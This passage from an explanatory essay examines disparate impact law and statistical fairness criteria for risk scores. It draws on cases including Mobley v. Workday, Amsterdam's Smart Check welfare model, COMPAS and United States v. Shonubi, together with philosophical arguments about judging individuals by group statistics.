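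The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Both suits also challenge other parts of the rule, including its ban on for-profit lenders using race or national origin to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

On the wording alone, the CFPB has the better argument. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and in 2015 the Supreme Court relied on a comparable phrase in the Fair Housing Act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination has no such phrase. The plaintiffs point out that the Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, but those words come from the Court's opinion rather than from Title VII.

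The history favours the plaintiffs. Regulators adopted the effects test in 1977, a year after Congress expanded the Act, and kept it for 49 years. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, but the Supreme Court has said that early and consistent interpretations can be especially useful, which supports the 1977 interpretation more than the 2026 one. The failed bills are weaker evidence, since a bill can fail for many reasons.

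The constitutional argument depends on how a lender reduces a disparity. A lender that raised Group A's scores until the ratio reached 0.8 would be treating applicants differently by ethnicity. If it instead chose whichever of two equally accurate models had the smaller disparity, it would apply one formula to everyone, although a court might still object that it chose the model with race in mind.

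### Which laws still allow these claims

An executive order can stop federal agencies from bringing disparate impact cases, but it cannot remove a right that Congress wrote into law. The CFPB's rule does not bind courts, so borrowers can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and argue that the agency is wrong. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act prohibits disparate impact, but according to Black and colleagues, other courts have consistently found that it does.

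| Law | What it covers | Are disparate impact claims possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Yes, Congress wrote the test into the law in 1991 |
| Fair Housing Act | Renting, selling and mortgages | Yes, since *Inclusive Communities* at the latest |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All lending | Disputed between the CFPB and earlier court decisions |
| State laws, such as those of New York and Illinois | Lending and other areas, depending on the state | Often yes |
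| The Constitution's equal protection guarantee | Government decisions | No, claimants must prove intent |

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity does not by itself mean a public agency has violated the Constitution. The high audit rates for Black taxpayers would therefore not be enough to win a constitutional case against the IRS. The claimants would also need evidence that officials wanted to audit Black taxpayers more often.

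On 17 September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said they would keep enforcing protections against intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impacts. Their guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New York's financial regulator had sent lenders a similar reminder on the day the CFPB published its rule. A national lender that stopped testing its models could therefore still face claims from states and borrowers.

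### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent US case about automated hiring is a disparate impact claim against Workday, which sells screening software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after companies that used Workday's platform rejected more than 100 of his applications, often within minutes. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. She accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers it serves. In 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

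On 22 June 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss most of the case. Sellers reports that claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained, as did a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She also held that Workday could be liable under California law for screening people outside the state, because it allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters.

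These rulings decided only which claims could proceed, not whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That answers a charge of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, since Duke Power's diploma requirement also looked at a qualification rather than at race. Workday also says that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and the results of those tests would be more relevant to disparate impact.

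According to court filings, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's tools during the period the case covers. With numbers that large, even a tiny gap between groups would be statistically significant, so the parties would have to argue about how big the gap is, whether the software caused it, and whether applicants were equally qualified.

### The Dutch student grant checks

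European law can treat a neutral score as indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive, the organisation has to show that its rule serves a legitimate aim and that nothing less burdensome would have worked. In a US case, the claimant has to identify the less burdensome alternative.

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help choose whose living arrangements to check, sometimes with a home visit. Students got higher scores if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents' home. Students with a migration background are more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so DUO checked them disproportionately often. In March 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. The government later set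 aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students whom DUO had penalised after these checks.

DUO's aim was legitimate, and using distance made some sense. A student who claims to have moved two streets from home has a less obvious reason to move than one who now studies in another city. Education type is more like the diploma in *Griggs*. If vocational and university students misuse the grant equally often, using education type increases the disparity without finding any more fraud.

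Suppose 20% of students with the larger grant live near their parents, and 4% of those students misuse the grant, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose also that half the students who live nearby have a migration background, compared with a fifth of the others. The table shows the results of 1,000 checks.

| | Random checks | Checks only on students living near their parents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of misuse found | 24 | 40 |
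| Students with a migration background checked | 260 | 500 |

With the profile, DUO finds 16 more cases but also checks 240 more students with a migration background, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A court would have to decide whether the extra cases justify that burden, and whether DUO could have found them by asking students for a rental contract before visiting their homes.

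## What do statistical fairness criteria require when base rates differ?

How fair DUO's checks on student grants look depends on what one compares. An auditor could compare groups by how many students DUO checked, how many honest students it checked, or how often its checks found nothing. Researchers have turned comparisons like these into formal fairness criteria. When two groups have different base rates, a useful but imperfect score can't meet all of these criteria, so an agency has to choose among them.

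| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The model flags the same share of each group |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people without the outcome, it flags the same share of each group |
| Equal false discovery rates | Among people it flags, the share without the outcome is the same in each group |
| Calibration within groups | In each group, about 10% of people with a score of 10% have the outcome, and so on for every score |

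Calibration concerns the score, while the other criteria, as the table states them, concern the results of flagging everyone above a threshold set by an agency.

### Chouldechova's identity

In Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, one equation links the error rates to the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, or one minus the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag.

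The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, 300 people have the outcome. If the FNR is 0.4, the model misses 120 of them and flags 180. If the PPV is 0.6, those 180 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the model must also have flagged 120 people without the outcome. There are 700 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or 17%. The table repeats the calculation for a group with a base rate of 10%.

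| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 4% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model misses the same share of cases in each. But it flags people without the outcome almost four times as often in Group A as in Group B. When the first two rates are equal across groups, this ratio depends only on the base rates. It is the odds of having the outcome in Group A (3 to 7) divided by the odds in Group B (1 to 9).

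To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 4% with equally reliable flags, the model would have to miss 84% of the group's cases instead of 40%. It could reach 4% and still find 180 cases if much better information about Group A made about 85% of its flags correct.

A useful model can avoid the conflict only if the base rates are equal or the PPV is 1 in both groups. A model with a PPV of 1 never flags anyone wrongly, though it may still miss people.

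### The Kleinberg theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. No score can meet all three unless the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If base rates are equal, an agency can meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that does not help it decide whom to check. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as to software.

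A score can be calibrated in each group and still give equal error rates when base rates differ, so the common summary of this as a conflict between the two is not quite right. In the first lending example, where the groups had default rates of 10% and 5%, the aware score is calibrated in each group. If the lender refuses everyone with a poor file, the false positive and false negative rates are 20% in both groups. The theorem still holds, because the average score of people who would repay differs between the groups, at 8.3% in Group A and 4.5% in Group B.

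Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that stricter versions of the criteria, which require parity or equal error rates at every possible threshold, conflict even in pairs. Parity at every threshold is incompatible with calibration because calibrated scores average to the base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same distribution of scores. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, since some further comparison between the groups will always show a difference. This result treats any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, but a model that uses age need not be unfair just because one group is younger than the other.

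An agency could settle for calibration and one equal error rate, such as the false negative rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* finds that this is possible, but that it works no better than taking an existing model and randomizing a percentage of its predictions. The agency would have to ignore useful information about some people to make the groups' error rates match.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

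Amsterdam faced this choice when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as applicants' assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, age and gender.

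The city shared the model and its test results with journalists. The figures below are for the first version and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

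Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are mistakes. That rate was higher for Dutch applicants.

These figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. The model predicted whether an application was worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation, so these are not rates of fraud. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

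### The city's choice of criterion

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all the people in each group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on how efficiently the model worked.

This is a sensible concern, but the measure divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation and so could not be wrongly flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would still have faced a higher risk of investigation.

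To reduce the gap, the city reweighted its training data by whether applicants had a Western or non-Western nationality. Suppose each group has 100 files, and 60 of the non-Western files and 40 of the Western files were worth investigating. If each of those 60 files counts as five-sixths of a file and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, both groups have a weighted total of 50 files worth investigating. The developer then gives the remaining non-Western files more weight and the remaining Western files less. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the outcome, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with it. Like the Pope and Sydnor correction, reweighting requires applicants' nationality only during training.

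Reweighting may bring the model closer to the truth if the original gap came from caseworkers' prejudice. But if non-Western applicants really did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, reweighting makes the model worse at predicting those errors.

The first model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. After reweighting, the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly equal rates, but the gap between parents and people without children grew. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

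### The 2023 pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

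Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low because applications worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. A low threshold would explain the number of wrong flags, but not why they fell more heavily on Dutch applicants. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and chance may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the figures that had been made equal in one set of files were unequal in the next.

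The city ended the experiment in November 2023, at an estimated cost of about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The work went back to caseworkers, although the city's own tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city still says in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists the model as out of use but does not mention the pilot's results.

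### Does reducing one disparity always increase another?

The theorems show that when base rates differ, a model can't remove every disparity, but if a model is poor enough, its developer can reduce several at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole and presents it as mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

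Suppose the model in the earlier table also misreads foreign payslips, and therefore wrongly flags another 100 people in Group A.

| | Group A before the repair | Group A after the repair | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| False discovery rate | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Correcting the error narrows three gaps without widening any. The developer faces a trade-off only after the correction, because equalising the false positive rates would then make either the false discovery rates or the false negative rates unequal.

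In Amsterdam, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after reweighting. This was predictable from the first model's results, in which Dutch applicants had the lower false positive rate but the higher false discovery rate. To bring their false positive rate closer to that of non-Dutch applicants, the model had to flag more Dutch applicants who looked less risky, and a larger share of those flags would be wrong. If non-Dutch applicants had been worse off on both measures, a higher threshold for them would normally have narrowed both gaps. Reweighting gave the model no new information about anyone, so it could mostly only move errors between groups.

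An agency may also accept small differences between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on five real data sets in which many models came close to equality on three measures at once, even when base rates differed moderately. This was easier when the agency could flag only a few people. But a difference can be small in percentage points and large as a ratio. If the model in the table found only 5% of the cases in each group, with flags as reliable as before, the false positive rates would be 1.4% and 0.4%. The gap is only one percentage point, but innocent members of Group A would be flagged almost four times as often as those in the other group.

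### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate began with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

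Both were right about the figures. Chouldechova found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, according to the records. If the ratings were equally reliable for both groups and the false negative rates were equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS rated a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders as low risk.

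The quality of such tools remains moderate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. They add that very few studies report calibration, although the tools' defenders often rely on it.

### Which criteria matter morally?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual criteria that fairness could require. He imagines people in two rooms. Each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The algorithm seems perfectly fair because it treats everyone alike and uses the best possible evidence.

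Suppose that in Room A, ten coins have an 80% chance of heads and ten have a 20% chance, while in Room B the chances are 60% and 40%. About half the coins in each room will land heads. If the algorithm predicts each coin's more likely outcome, it will wrongly predict heads for about 20% of the coins that land tails in Room A and 40% in Room B. The false negative and false discovery rates differ in the same way. If this algorithm is fair, then fairness does not require equal error rates.

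Hedden's argument does not show that calibration is sufficient for fairness. The lender in the previous section that gave every applicant their group's default rate as a score was calibrated, yet it refused every member of Group A who would have repaid and no one in Group B. This difference appears in the false positive rates, which were 100% for Group A and 0% for Group B, but not in a test of calibration. Real scores also differ from Hedden's labelled coins because an agency chooses which facts to collect. If it knows less about one group, that group's members will resemble the people in Room B.

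The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that error rates matter morally. In her view, equally reliable scores help an official decide what to believe about people, but fairness mainly concerns how the official treats them. Any threshold trades off wrongly flagging people against missing cases. A criminal court, for example, accepts that some guilty people will go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, officials may be making that tradeoff less favorably for one of them. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

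Comparing groups by her ratio can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by false positive rate. In the table based on Chouldechova's equation, the model makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups, although the false positive rates are 17% and 4%. Smart Check's first version fails her test because it wrongly flagged about 73 non-Dutch applicants for every 100 non-Dutch cases it missed, but only about 52 Dutch applicants for every 100 Dutch cases it missed.

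The main objection to error rates is that they depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote a version of this objection from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who attribute part of the COMPAS disparity to Black defendants' more frequent prior arrests. Suppose 1,000 people who obviously pose no risk join Group A in the earlier table. The model flags none of them, so the group's false positive rate falls from 17% to 7%. But the model treats every original member as it did before, so the lower rate does not seem to make it any fairer to the 120 people it wrongly flagged.

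This objection defeats a rule that error rates must always be equal. It has less force against Hellman's more modest claim, because an unequal ratio can still give an agency reason to check for missing data or a badly chosen threshold. The objection also applies to false discovery rates, which are 20% and 40% in Hedden's rooms even though every score is correct.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

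Some critics argue that fairness constraints make risk tools less accurate and so endanger the public. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is a flawed measure of crime, and that an adjustment does not reduce public safety if it is no larger than the racial bias in arrests.

Researchers tested models on COMPAS data, using follow-up records to see whom police rearrested within two years. When they required a model to rate similar shares of Black and other defendants high-risk, it rated almost nobody high-risk.

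| | Ordinary model | Model with statistical parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rearrested and rated high-risk | 155 of 262 | 12 of 262 |
| Other defendants rearrested and rated high-risk | 55 of 179 | 8 of 179 |
| Black defendants not rearrested but rated high-risk | 63 of 359 | 2 of 359 |
| Other defendants not rearrested but rated high-risk | 27 of 444 | 1 of 444 |

Bias in arrests could justify lowering Black defendants' scores relative to those of others, but it can't easily justify a model that misses about 95% of rearrests in both groups. Unless rearrest has almost nothing to do with crime, this model has lost most of its value as a warning. Releasing more people may be good policy, but a court could do that without a risk score.

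A second test, which aimed for equal error rates, supports the argument better. The adjusted model rated 129 of the 262 rearrested Black defendants high-risk, down from 200, and wrongly rated 27 Black defendants high-risk, down from 96. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how biased the arrests are and how harmful detention is.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list do not include prior arrests, so part of the gap may reflect differences in people's records. They are right that accuracy at predicting rearrest is a poor measure of public safety, but their experiments do not show that fairness constraints involve no tradeoff.

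### How the criteria compare with the law

Each criterion resembles a legal rule or a kind of legal evidence, but none matches exactly.

| Criterion | Closest legal idea | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The four-fifths rule in US disparate impact cases | A low ratio only starts the argument, and the organisation can still justify it |
| Equal false positive rates | The burden on innocent residents in the Bulgarian electricity meter case | The court weighed that burden but did not require equal rates |
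| Equal false discovery rates | Hit rates as evidence that officials hold one group to a harsher standard | Hit rates can differ even when officials apply the same standard to everyone |
| Calibration within groups | The defence that a score measures real risk | *Manhart* rejected accurate averages for women and men as a defence |

Calibration has the longest history as a professional standard. Chouldechova notes that specialists in educational and psychological testing describe a calibrated test as free of "predictive bias". But a lender may be unable to meet this standard lawfully. In the US lending audit, only the aware model, which used group membership, was calibrated for every group.

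None of the four criteria corresponds to disparate treatment, because they compare groups, while the "but for" test concerns one person. An agency could meet one of the criteria by equalising false positive rates, investigating members of Group A who score above 60 and members of Group B who score above 50. This would be direct discrimination, because a member of Group B with a score of 55 would be investigated, while a member of Group A with the same score would not.

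## Does scoring by ethnicity hold people responsible for what others did?

Even Black borrowers who repaid their loans would have paid more interest under the aware model in the US lending audit. A common objection is that this holds people responsible for what others did. That is, someone who has done nothing wrong is made worse off because other members of their ethnic group defaulted or broke the law, and would not be if they belonged to another group but were otherwise the same.

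Holding an applicant responsible for what others did could mean that the lender blames the applicant for other people's defaults, makes the applicant bear the consequences of those defaults, or fails to judge the applicant on their own choices.

Giving someone a risk score is not the same as blaming them. A lender that puts an applicant's risk of default at 10% does not claim that the applicant has done anything wrong, just as a doctor who puts a patient's risk of diabetes at 10% does not accuse the patient of anything. Blame can come later, as it did when Dutch tax officials labelled parents fraudsters over small errors.

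### Paying for other people's defaults

It is harder to deny that scoring by ethnicity makes people pay for others' defaults, but nearly every lender does this. Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers, with default rates of 10% and 5%. Each default costs the lender $5,000, and the lender covers its losses by charging every borrower an upfront fee. If everyone pays the same fee, it is $375. If the lender sets a separate fee for each group, Group A borrowers pay $500 each and Group B borrowers pay $250.

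Borrowers who repay cover other people's defaults whether or not the lender uses ethnicity. The lender could avoid this only if it knew in advance who would default. Under the single fee, members of Group B pay $125 more than their own group's defaults cost. Using ethnicity changes whose defaults each borrower pays for, so critics need to explain why an ethnic group is the wrong set of people to share costs with.

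Insurers routinely group people this way. Lever points out that private insurance is impossible if companies can't charge bad risks more or turn them away, and she sees nothing inherently objectionable in charging inexperienced drivers more. But she says premiums should not keep most young people off the road, because they would then never gain the experience that could lower their premiums. Age also differs from ethnicity because most drivers face a surcharge for youth for only a few years, while a surcharge for ethnicity falls on the same people all their lives. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court accepted that insurance involves subsidies but still did not let an employer base its workers' pension payments on sex.

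Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, argues that treating people as an average is acceptable in insurance but may be degrading in hiring. Insurance customers knowingly accept it in return for protection against large losses. Job applicants get no such protection, and often do not know which facts count against them. Work is also a larger part of most people's identity, so applicants reasonably expect employers to look at what they have done rather than treat them as "bundles of risk". Lending falls in between, because borrowers expect a lender to assess their risk, but the lender does so to protect itself.

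The consequences of a score matter too. An applicant who is charged more for a loan still gets it and knows the extra cost. A refusal can do more harm, and it removes the chance to prove the lender wrong by repaying. An investigation lets innocent people clear their names but still burdens them because of what others did, which was part of the EU Court of Justice's concern about the Bulgarian electricity meters. A court that punishes people also blames them, so if it relies on group statistics to decide what they did, it can't defend this by distinguishing prediction from blame.

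### The Shonubi case

On 10 December 1991, Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen living in New Jersey, flew into New York's JFK Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. A chemist weighed the heroin in four of them and estimated the total at 427.4 grams. A jury convicted him for that trip alone. But under federal sentencing rules, judges also counted drugs from related offences, and Judge Jack Weinstein concluded that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips.

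Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams. This raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and he sentenced the defendant to 151 months. An appeals court rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence" of the amount.

Weinstein then obtained records of 117 other people who had swallowed heroin, flown in from Nigeria and been arrested at JFK during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. They had carried an average of 432.1 grams. A government expert had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random, add them up and repeat this 100,000 times. From the results, the expert estimated a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams in total on his seven earlier trips.

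That estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. Court-appointed experts thought couriers learn to swallow more with practice. They started from the smallest load in the records, increased it on each trip up to Shonubi's last load, and got a total for all eight trips of 1,930 or 1,479 grams, depending on how quickly they assumed he learned. The government's simulation also drew on different couriers for the seven trips, which let heavy and light loads cancel out. If one person tends to carry similar amounts each time, the simulation understated the uncertainty in the total. Weinstein settled on a figure between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With an increase for lying at his trial, Shonubi's sentence was again 151 months.

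The appeals court overturned Shonubi's sentence a second time. Newman (1997) explained in *United States v. Shonubi* that the court wanted evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, such as his drug records, his admissions or testimony about his deals. The records of the 117 couriers arguably gave some basis for an estimate, but they described other people's crimes. Estimating the contents of all 103 balloons from four of them was different because Shonubi had carried them all.

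Newman left open whether judges could use group statistics alongside specific evidence. The court was especially cautious because the sentencing rules punished people for conduct outside their conviction as severely as if a jury had convicted them of it. In May 1997, Weinstein reduced the sentence, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

### Why that group and not another?

In *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), Colyvan, Regan and Ferson asked why the court should compare Shonubi with Nigerian couriers at JFK and not with some other group he belonged to. He was also studying architecture and working as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, according to Weinstein's 1995 opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*. The average toll collector presumably smuggles no heroin, so comparing him with toll collectors would have given an estimate near zero.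 Few people would choose that comparison, since Shonubi was a convicted courier, but the court still needs a reason to compare him with Nigerian couriers, and their average load cannot provide one.

Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of an outcome, and it is unclear which rate, if any, is the individual's own risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a nurse from Group A applies for a loan. She rents her home and moved to the country three years ago. The table shows how past borrowers who resemble her behaved.

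| Past borrowers | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
| Members of Group A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Nurses | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Nurses from Group A | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Nurses from Group A who rent | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Nurses from Group A who arrived in the past five years | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Her estimated risk is 10% if the lender looks only at ethnicity and 2% if it looks only at occupation. The narrowest possible group may not give a better estimate, because narrow groups soon become too small to trust. If the true default rate is 4%, a group of five borrowers will have no defaults about 82% of the time. The two narrowest groups in the table also give very different estimates.

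Developers still face this problem with machine learning, because they decide which facts a model can use. They can test whether adding occupation improves predictions for new borrowers. An improvement would be a good reason to add it, but would not show that 4% is this nurse's true risk. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, not only those that define a probability as a frequency within a group.

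*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) uses the reference class problem to criticise a common defence of calibration. Hedden and others argue that if a score is calibrated within each ethnic group, it is equally good evidence whatever a person's ethnicity. But if the lender scores everyone in Group A at 10%, the score is calibrated for the group and still far too high for its nurses, 4% of whom default.

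Hu adds that only a perfect model could be calibrated within every group, because for any other model one could form a group from the people it got wrong. A lender can reasonably ignore a group formed this way. Ignoring nurses is harder to justify, and a lender that defends the 10% score as accurate has put the applicant's ethnicity ahead of her occupation without explaining why.

### The gatecrasher and the red cab

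Many lawyers and philosophers think that statistics alone cannot justify holding someone liable, even when the probability is high. Pundik (2008), in *Statistical Evidence and Individual Litigants*, imagines lawsuits against two football fans, Humpty and Hatter, for entering a match without a ticket. A witness who is right nine times out of ten reports seeing Humpty sneak through the fence. The only evidence against Hatter is that 1,000 people watched the match and only 100 bought tickets. Both cases seem to have a one-in-ten chance of error, but it seems right to hold Humpty liable and wrong to hold Hatter liable. If the attendance figures were enough, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 100 who had paid.

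*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) suggests that purely statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the event in question. In its example, a cab weaves across the road and causes an accident, and Red Cab operates six of the ten cabs in town that night. Neither the accident nor that figure explains the other. If a witness saw a red cab, however, the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers earlier that evening would also count as evidence about the company, because it could explain why one of them drove badly.

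Statistics can pass Thomson's test. For example, an employer's intent to discriminate may explain why the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population, and it would also explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant.

Under her test, large debts count as evidence about a borrower because they can cause a default. Ethnicity at most correlates with possible causes, such as having no relatives who can lend money in an emergency, and a particular member of the group may have several such relatives.

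But Thomson's reason for wanting causal evidence does not apply to lenders. She compares a verdict to telling someone "I know". If Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, he will probably lose, but a friend should not tell him "I know you are going to lose" and advise him to throw the tickets away. In her view, saying that requires something that guarantees the result, and a jury that imposes liability needs a similar guarantee. A lender that charges for a 10% risk does not claim to know that the applicant will default. Schmalbeck, in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, finds her main argument unconvincing even for courts, though he is not certain it is wrong.

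### Sensitivity and incentives

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) calls a court's finding against a defendant sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had the defendant been innocent. If Humpty had bought a ticket, the witness probably would not have reported seeing him at the fence. But the attendance figures would have been almost the same if Hatter had bought one, so a court that relied on them would still have ruled against him.

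However, Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine choosing which of two legal systems their children will live under. The first convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the second convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, more accurate system.

Their case against bare statistics is therefore about incentives. If 98% of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers and courts convict on that basis, someone arriving at the gate will face conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him almost no reason to buy one.

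They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, that convicting someone on statistics punishes them for belonging to a reference class. They argue that the court punishes the crime and uses the statistics only as evidence of it. This is right about the court's purpose, but an innocent person's conviction could still depend on what other people had done.

*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* gives a reason specific to the state. Trials can wrongly harm people, so the state must take care to prevent this, and it does not take enough care if it relies on statistics that leave open whether a defendant is innocent. The argument could extend to a benefits agency that stops a family's payments because of a score, but it is less clear that a bank has the same duty.

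### Do these arguments apply to lending and hiring?

Lenders and employers decide who gets loans and jobs, not who is guilty. Enoch and colleagues accept that using statistics to allocate resources may not be suspicious at all, whereas using them to blame someone might be.

A lender that refuses people because of their ethnicity fails the sensitivity test, since it would have refused them even if they had been certain to repay. But lenders that use other inputs often fail it too, because they have to decide before anyone knows whether an applicant will repay, and many people with poor credit files would have repaid.

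The argument from incentives is more useful here because applicants can often influence their files. In the first lending example, applicants with a good file have a risk of 2.7% in Group A and 1.3% in Group B. If the lender refuses everyone above 2%, members of Group A gain nothing from a good file and have less reason to pay their bills on time. If the limit is 10%, a good file is enough to get a loan in both groups.

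When the lender adjusts its price instead, including ethnicity can strengthen the incentive to have a good file. If each default costs the lender $5,000 and it charges each borrower the expected loss, a borrower with a good file pays about $1,400 less than one with a poor file in Group A, and about $800 less in Group B. The argument from incentives therefore counts against scores in which ethnicity outweighs anything the applicant can do, but not against every score that includes ethnicity.

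### The autonomy argument

Wanting to be judged on one's own choices is partly a matter of autonomy. The best-known version of this argument in evidence law is Wasserman's *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* (1991). As Pundik summarises it, a court that relies on statistics about other people treats the defendant as a mechanism whose behaviour is already fixed, rather than as someone who can decide how to act. Pundik thinks the argument is promising but has substantial deficiencies.

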